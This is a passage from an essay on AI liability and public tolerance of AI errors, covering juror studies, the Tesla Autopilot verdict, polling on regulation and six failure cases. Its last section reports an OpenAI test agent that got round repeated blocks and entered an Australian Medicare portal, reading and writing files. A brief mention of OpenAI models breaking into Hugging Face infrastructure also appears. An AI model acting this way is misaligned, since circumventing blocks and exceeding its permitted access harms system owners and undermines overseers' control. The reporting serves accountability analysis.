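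These results fit the earlier finding that people judge a machine somewhat more harshly than a person when it drives alone and hurts someone. By contrast, the men in Bigman's lawsuit study found a company less liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated, though they were judging a claim that required proof of intent. A developer's prospects before a jury may therefore depend more on the type of harm than on jurors' general attitude to AI.

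Expectations of AI can also decide cases where the AI's maker is not on trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The experiment randomly varied whether participants read that an AI had examined the same scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether they learned its error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed. Two of the figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

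| What participants read about the AI | Share who found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

Mock jurors judged a doctor who missed a brain bleed much more harshly when an AI had found it. In the chest case, AZmed reports that 79% sided against the doctor when the AI found the abnormality, compared with 64% when the AI also missed it. But when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, its alert on the brain scan no longer counted heavily against the doctor. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggested that people tend to think AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

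Knowledge that AI makes mistakes reduced the doctor's liability here, not the developer's. If people assume that an AI is accurate, they hold anyone who overrules it to that standard. A developer whose product has a better reputation than it deserves could therefore leave its customers exposed in court without being questioned itself.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, distrust of the AI would not obviously help the doctor, so the effect of the error rate in that case needs another explanation. Participants may have reasoned that if an AI that rarely misses bleeds had missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see.

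Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that earlier American experiments found the same tendency to punish doctors who reject an AI's advice, and that in some legal systems court-appointed experts decide such questions instead of lay jurors. An expert who already knows how often the software raises false alarms might give an alarm less weight.

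In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered the responsibility of a driver and a manufacturer for a crash involving an automated system. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

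Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver's inattention possible. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

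These jurors clearly thought McGee was the more careless party, but they still imposed a very large penalty on the manufacturer. Their verdict is some evidence against the fear that the human behind the wheel will get all the blame, as Vasquez got the criminal punishment after the Uber crash. But it is only one verdict, most lawsuits settle, and those that reach a jury are not typical.

A federal appeals court may overturn some or all of the verdict. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The case is pending there, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

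The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also taken Tesla's side, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court won't void the judgment, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If that limit is based only on the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensation, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million. Elected officials can thus try to reduce the liability that a jury has imposed on a company.

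### Rules that protect victims from lenient or misdirected blame

Legislators can design liability rules so that a victim's compensation depends less on whom people want to blame. The most familiar is strict liability, which makes a developer's efforts irrelevant, so a juror who thinks the developer did its best has no reason to excuse it. This protection is incomplete where the definition of a defect depends on consumers' expectations, because a product may not count as defective if consumers expect and tolerate its errors. A risk-utility test or a fixed safety requirement avoids most of this problem.

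Under employer-style liability, a company would take on any fault that jurors assigned to its AI. The rule would match the one for employers, who generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It would prevent the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found when mock jurors had to reassign the AI's share of fault.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues for treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their inaccuracies. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace the writers.

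This is persuasive about incentives, but the comparison with employees is weaker because an employer usually pays only if the employee did something wrong, and courts have no settled way to decide whether a language model was careless. They could ask whether the same conduct would have been careless in a person, which works for bad refund advice but less well for mistakes that no person would make. The rule would also make the deployer pay, not necessarily the developer.

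Joint and several liability protects a victim when several parties caused the same harm and one of them cannot pay. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. Under the alternative, several liability, each party owes only its own share. Suppose a hiring tool's discrimination costs an applicant $100,000, and the employer who used the tool has gone bankrupt. The table shows what the applicant can collect from the developer if jurors assign it 60% of the fault, and if more lenient jurors assign it only 30%.

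| Rule (invented example) | Developer 60% at fault | Developer 30% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the jurors' leniency toward the developer does not reduce the applicant's compensation. It can still benefit the developer if the employer is solvent, because the two companies then divide the damages according to their shares of fault, and the developer pays $30,000 instead of $60,000. The rule therefore does more to protect the applicant's compensation than to maintain financial pressure on the developer. If jurors assign the developer no fault, however, the applicant cannot collect anything from it.

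Tesla owes only its 33% share of the roughly $129 million in compensation, or $42.6 million, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Under the older rule, it might have owed up to $86 million more, less any credit for the victims' separate settlement with McGee.

The new EU directive goes further in protecting victims. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the harm. If a careless user and a defective AI system together injure a bystander, the bystander can recover everything from the manufacturer, however much a court blames the user. Only the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, so victims can still recover less when blame shifts to them.

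A law that Colorado passed in 2026 requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer of an automated tool when someone sues over discrimination by the tool. Each one's share depends on how much it contributed. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and education. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the American law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes this as a replacement for joint and several liability. The law does not go quite that far, since it creates no such liability but leaves it in place where existing law permits it.

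A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. This gives developers a reason to describe a tool's proper uses clearly, but also to describe them narrowly and then argue that the deployer went beyond them.

Other parts of the law limit how blame can be shifted. Using an automated tool is no excuse for breaking other laws, so an employer cannot defend itself by saying that the algorithm made the decision. A court may not assign part of the liability to the person who suffered the discrimination unless existing law allows it. Contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination are void, so a powerful developer cannot sell a biased tool and make its customer pay for the developer's share of the liability.

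But dividing liability by relative fault requires someone to judge fault, and a court that sees the developer as a distant supplier of neutral software may assign the developer a small share. Few algorithms discriminate as openly as the one in the study by Lima and colleagues, so a claimant will need evidence about how the tool worked.

The Colorado law helps only partly with this. After an adverse decision, a person can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for a human review where commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An applicant who wants compensation has to sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

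## Whether tolerant users still demand regulation

Legislators passed Colorado's law, and they answer partly to voters. If people who tolerate AI errors also stopped wanting rules for AI companies, developers would escape political pressure as well as complaints and lawsuits. American polls from 2025 and 2026 show little sign of this. People are using AI more and remain wary of it, although the polls are better evidence of their general unease than of the rules they want.

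### More use and no less worry

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that the share of American adults using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used chatbots daily by February 2026, but that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on them and society than a positive one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that use was rising while opinions of AI were worsening.

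Several pollsters have asked about the pace of AI. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports adults' views on its advance. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which the Associated Press and NORC asked 2,140 adults about its development.

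| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

YouGov (2026) found a higher figure, 71%, in early May. None of these pollsters campaigns for or against AI rules, which makes loaded questions less likely.

Support for controlling AI in general is weak evidence of support for mandatory incident reports or stricter liability. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast does not necessarily want a company to pay when its chatbot gets a refund policy wrong. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)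 quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing the job to self-driving trucks, and a law that addressed that worry would not help someone in Jake Moffatt's position.

### Whether users are the ones who worry

Some people who use AI also worry about it, because the two groups are too large to be entirely separate. NORC's figures imply that about 62% of adults used AI at least occasionally in November 2025, and 64% told AP-NORC the following September that it was developing too fast. If both figures held at the same time, they would add up to 126% of adults, so at least 26% of adults, or about 42% of users, must belong to both groups. If use and worry were unrelated, 64% of users would think AI was developing too fast.

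Daily users are 21% of adults, so by the same arithmetic they could all be among the people who are happy with the pace. Differences by age give a further but inconsistent hint. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to favour slower, more careful development. A month later, it found older voters more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Young people may be comfortable with AI in their own lives and still want companies to build it carefully.

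Researchers could directly test whether tolerance weakens demand for rules by asking the same people how they judged a particular AI error and which rules they wanted, then checking whether the most lenient people wanted the fewest rules.

### What people choose when they compare rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked more precisely what people want from regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between two packages whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

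Each package was a hypothetical proposal for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. It put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Safety mattered most to participants, who chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. They preferred government over firms and international over national rules by only about 3 points each. Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

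| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
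| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |

Participants also said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, and so did people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Those who expected AI to affect them personally also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. These findings are associations, but they make it plausible that someone can think well of an AI company, rely on its product and still want the government to regulate it. People assign blame for an error that has already happened, whereas their support for regulation seems to depend more on what they fear will happen next.

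The experiment provides less evidence about accountability for ordinary errors. The proposals did not specify whether companies would have to report incidents or compensate victims, and "safety" could be interpreted in many ways. In the workplace scenarios, participants also showed no clear preference between government and company authority. That setting includes hiring software, and the evidence of leniency towards algorithms is strongest for discrimination in hiring.

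### How the comparison with humans changes the answer

People's concern about AI also depends on what they compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, including the United Kingdom. Participants judged, in random order, how likely an AI system and human recruiters were to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring.

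Participants who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about the AI, and those who thought about the AI first became more critical of the humans. Both shifts favour the AI, although participants learned nothing about how any real system performed. The university's account gives no effect sizes, so the shifts could be small.

The survey measured fear of discrimination, not support for regulation, but that fear could easily affect support. A company defending a hiring tool can ask the public to compare it with a prejudiced manager, while a critic can suggest comparing it with a properly tested tool. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings and never show that a particular system is fair. Stoeckel also thought voters might press governments to use more AI.

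The comparison already appears in policy arguments. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an article for the think tank AEI, Lyons (2025) argued that well-calibrated AI can reduce the effect of human bias, and that over-regulating it could lock in flawed human decisions. This may well be true of some systems, but the Exeter result suggests that the argument could also persuade people about systems for which it is false.

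### Whether failures change what people want

A serious AI failure might lead tolerant users to demand regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where prominent events have strongly affected people's views on regulation. The cleanest test would be to give a randomly chosen group of participants a report of an AI failure, then ask all participants about regulation.

Polls taken before and after real incidents are weak evidence of how those incidents change opinion. OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure between a Pew poll in February 2026 and an AP-NORC poll in September, yet the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. If unsure respondents were excluded from both polls, the share would be 75% in Pew's and about 65% in AP-NORC's. The effect of the polls' different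 answer options is large enough to hide a rise or create an apparent fall.

Politicians reacted more visibly. On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. A week later, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported two more proposals by Democrats, a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and a Senate framework on "catastrophic" risks.

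The House draft seems the most likely of these three proposals to help with everyday errors. Public alarm about hacking and loss of control can lead to rules that address those risks but not errors such as wrong refund advice.

### Why strong opinion may produce little law

AP-NORC asked about human control as a priority within AI policy, so the results do not show how AI ranks against prices or health care when people vote. A politician can ignore a concern that 80% of voters share without losing votes if they all vote on other issues.

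Neither party has much to gain from the issue so far. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of the handling of the issue by President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI development. Party differences may be widening. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points (76% and 54%). Differences in the pollsters' methods could explain the change, so this is only a hint.

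Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 61% chose some part of government, but they split between state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). That left the technology industry as the most common single choice, at 28%. A month later, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, so some voters may want rules in principle but oppose any particular agency that would enforce them.

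The main legal dispute is also between the states and the federal government. States have passed much of the American law on AI, including the reporting rules in California and New York. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override existing state AI laws and rely on existing federal agencies for "light-touch" regulation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Supporters say a single national rule would be simpler. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating. Differing state laws are a problem for victims as well as companies. As The Fulcrum points out, a worker fired by an algorithm in Colorado has different legal options from one in a state without an AI law.

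Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state rules and put little in their place. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) warned against creating "a new shield for Big Tech". The administration's plans have changed repeatedly. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026), a member of Congress, wrote that the administration first proposed penalising states that had AI safety rules, then suggested federal vetting of models, then quickly backtracked.

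Companies have organised around these questions in a way that annoyed customers have not. Zephyr Teachout wrote in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that AI companies were seeking immunity from laws against collusion, an AI-only regulator, and the removal of state laws. Teachout is a critic of the industry, and a company could want a single specialist regulator for good reasons. Still, a company that could face large legal costs has much more reason to follow the wording of a bill than a customer who lost $50.

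After the November 2026 midterms, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted strong AI regulation but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Whether liability can replace regulation

In autumn 2026, several prominent opponents of AI regulation argued that lawsuits could take its place. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The investor Joe Lonsdale made a similar case in an interview that Sacks shared.

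In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kessler (2026) wrote that BMW and Mercedes had German approval for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but that in 2026 both paused them in favour of systems that require drivers to keep watching. The companies cited costs. Kessler was convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash if the driver was allowed to look away, and the driver if they were required to watch.

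If Kessler is right, the threat of lawsuits changed what the companies sold. But it may have done more to shift blame onto the driver, as a moral crumple zone, than to change how safe the cars were.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denied that this was an argument against regulation. He argued that aviation, which has both liability and regulation, could not be safe without rules on matters such as design. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, planes, drugs and financial services are each subject to standards, verification, incident reporting and liability.

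Marcus debated the question at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Hawley argued that industries usually capture the agencies meant to supervise them, while the threat of a huge lawsuit is a powerful tool. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. He said it was unclear, for example, how the law would deal with misinformation produced on a massive scale rather than a single false statement. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes as creating a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI.

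Marcus went too far in calling liability "pointless" without suitable regulation. Moffatt won under ordinary negligence law, and the Tesla jury needed no special AI statute either. But public tolerance is a reason to doubt that liability is enough, because lawsuits depend on victims who complain, while inspectors can examine a system without waiting for a complaint. Regulation can also fail, since it needs political support and an agency that does its job, and Hawley's worry about captured agencies is serious. A developer subject to both liability and regulation would find it harder to benefit from leniency in either.

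Some opponents of AI regulation, including the Cato Institute, also object to more lawsuits. In March 2026 Cato criticised a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let the federal government, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective AI systems. Its analysts argued that models behave unpredictably, that developers should not have to answer for their users' choices, and that private suits would hurt small companies more than large ones. They accepted that companies should answer for knowingly releasing flawed tools, but thought existing law probably covered this, and preferred to clarify how authorities enforce it.

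In the AEI article, Lyons opposed special liability rules for AI but insisted that companies remain responsible under ordinary law. Lyons praised Utah for ruling out the use of AI as a defence to breaches of its consumer protection law. By contrast, LawAI, a research institute, argued that liability is the best tool for many AI risks and opposed a federal moratorium that would stop states from using it.

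Cato emphasizes what a company knew, which could reward a developer for skipping tests. Carro and Lagnado's participants did not excuse skipping tests.

Cato's analysts also cited OpenAI's release of a model that flattered its users too much. Users complained and the company responded, which the analysts presented as evidence that developers can correct harms quickly after release. The correction worked in that case because users could see the problem and were annoyed enough to report it, whereas job applicants marked down by a hiring algorithm without their knowledge would have nothing to report.

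## What followed six public failures

Reactions to real failures are more complicated than reactions in experiments, because victims, journalists, politicians and companies all respond to one another. Six cases from 2020 to 2026 give some idea of how much public anger contributes to accountability. In one, anger forced a government to reverse a decision within days. In others, a regulator or a lawsuit was mainly responsible for the outcome. The latest case involved errors that gave few people a reason to complain.

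### England's exam grades

The pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, and the government cancelled exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. It then used a statistical formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. For most schools, the formula set the share of students who could get each grade:

share this year = share in past years + r × (forecast for this year's students − forecast for past students)

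The forecasts came from students' earlier exam results, and r was the fraction of students who had such results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's past physics students had earned an A, and the forecasts were 14% for this year's class and 12% for past classes. With complete records (r = 1), 12% of this year's class could get an A, and those students were chosen by the teachers' ranking. A brilliant student at a school where few had ever earned an A could therefore be denied one, whatever the teachers had predicted. Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions for very small classes, which were more common in private schools.

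When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions, and many students missed the grades their universities had asked for. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the results "robust", and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, ruled out a U-turn. Students protested outside the Department for Education. Some chanted obscenities about the algorithm, but protesters also demanded Williamson's resignation. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave students their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

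Anger was probably the main cause of the reversal, but there were other pressures. Scotland had abandoned a similar method on 11 August, lawyers were preparing challenges, and members of Johnson's own party were complaining. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. On 26 August, Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. By then people already blamed the government, because they knew who had chosen the formula.

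The government also corrected the error by scrapping the formula rather than repairing it. The share of A-levels awarded top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third, which left universities with too many qualified applicants. The case shows how protest can affect a public body that is both developer and deployer. It may not apply to private developers, because they don't depend on voters.

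### A robotaxi and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

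Cruise's first public statement described the human driver's part and the taxi's hard braking but left out the dragging. Cruise employees met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that these employees already knew about the dragging. They tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the taxi's first stop.

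On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. Over the next year it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete reports, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These payments, about $2.1 million in total, were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise, and they did far less harm than losing the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition, not the collision.

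San Franciscans had been complaining about robotaxis for months, and in August 2023 the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after another crash. The complaints may have made the DMV more willing to suspend Cruise's permits. But the DMV could suspend them on its own authority, and its grounds for doing so did not depend on public opinion.

In its statement, Cruise pointed to the human driver, who had caused the first impact. Once the dragging became public, the same statement made Cruise look evasive. Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, the taxi had no safety operator who could take the blame.

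### Glue on pizza

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its American search results. Within days people were sharing absurd summaries. One was a suggestion to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, apparently based on an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another was a recommendation to eat a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

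Google first replied that the examples came mostly from uncommon searches and did not represent most people's experience. On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, conceded in a blog post called *About last week* that some odd and inaccurate summaries had appeared, but said that other screenshots were fake. She said Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, such as limiting satire, relying less on users' posts that could mislead, and better detecting nonsensical questions.

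Mockery seems to have produced this correction in 16 days, without action by a regulator or a legal claim. It worked because the errors were ridiculous and people could enjoy them without having been harmed. A summary that gave the wrong dose of a medicine in sober language would be much more dangerous and much less likely to spread as a joke.

Despite the mockery, Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024 and to more than 100 in October, by which time it expected over a billion monthly users. That figure doesn't show that users had forgiven the glue advice, because the summaries appear automatically and avoiding them takes more effort than scrolling past them. People whom a summary had wronged had to go to court, as the Munich publishers did when they won an order against Google in 2026.

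### Two teenagers and their parents

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

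Each company responded publicly on the day it was sued, which was almost eight months after Setzer's death for Character.AI and more than four months after Raine's for OpenAI. Character.AI expressed condolences and described new safety measures, including a message directing users to a suicide prevention line. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and introduced parental controls about a month later. The timing suggests that publicity and legal risk prompted the announcements, although work on some of the changes may have started earlier.

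The companies were less conciliatory in court. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often shifted an AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim, and OpenAI proposed a similar shift to Raine, who was both.

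Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. The Raine case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

The deaths also influenced legislation. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which Garcia supported. Since January 2026 the law has required operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. People injured by a violation can sue. Garcia and Raine's father, Matthew, also testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

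Many people were angry at the companies, but only two families, who had lawyers, turned that anger into court orders, settlements and testimony. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, but if ChatGPT did, most of those cases would never reach a court.

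### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) outlines an incident on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), when OpenAI researchers were testing an internal model by having it look up public spending on medicines. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent found a way around the blocks and entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and investigators found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

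*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 11 August | 54 |
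| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 84 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 93 |
| Prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 98 |
| Government announces plans for a regulator | 10 November | 145 |

OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. It concerned a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. This was accurate, but it sounded more like a tip about the government's weak security than a confession. The government was also slow, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

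The economist John Quiggin (2026) argued that talk of a rogue agent draws attention away from the company. His column *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, which also ran in The Guardian, compared the breach with outages at the phone companies Telstra and Optus that left Australians unable to call the emergency number. Nobody blamed the phone companies' computers. But in the 1960s, "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse, and it became less convincing only as people learned that the fault lay in bad data or badly written programs.

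Quiggin wants people to make the same adjustment for AI agents. On this view, the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt or with the corporation that produced the software, and if nobody can work out which, each should be liable for the full loss. Quiggin expects the threat of liability to make companies ask what could go wrong before they run an agent. The complaint predates AI agents, and Malik (2023) used the technologist Rumman Chowdhury's phrase "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming machines for human decisions.

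Quiggin was right about the language. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* described a model that had hacked a government system "of its own volition". A government source quoted in Grattan's *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (2026) likened the breach to science fiction.

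But this language did not lead officials to excuse OpenAI. At the same press conference, Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach and that its use of a public mailbox was unacceptable. The government asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable, though he described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

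A weaker version of Quiggin's argument is more plausible. In September, officials' specific complaints were mostly about how OpenAI had reported the breach, and less about its decision to let an agent operate on the internet without the usual safeguards of a public product. This emphasis suited OpenAI, because improving its reporting procedure burdens it much less than changing how it tests its models.

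By November the government had moved closer to Quiggin's position. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also called for safety incentives as strong as the commercial incentives for speed. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review recommended considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

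Quiggin's remedy fits this case less well than the diagnosis. Quiggin imagined a user typing a request into ChatGPT or Claude, but OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the test, so there was no outside user to share the liability. The direct damage was also small, and a company that pays only for small damage has little reason to slow down. The government's investigation may have been the larger burden. Stone asked what OpenAI owed the people who had to deal with the breach, and ordinary liability for damage might not settle that.

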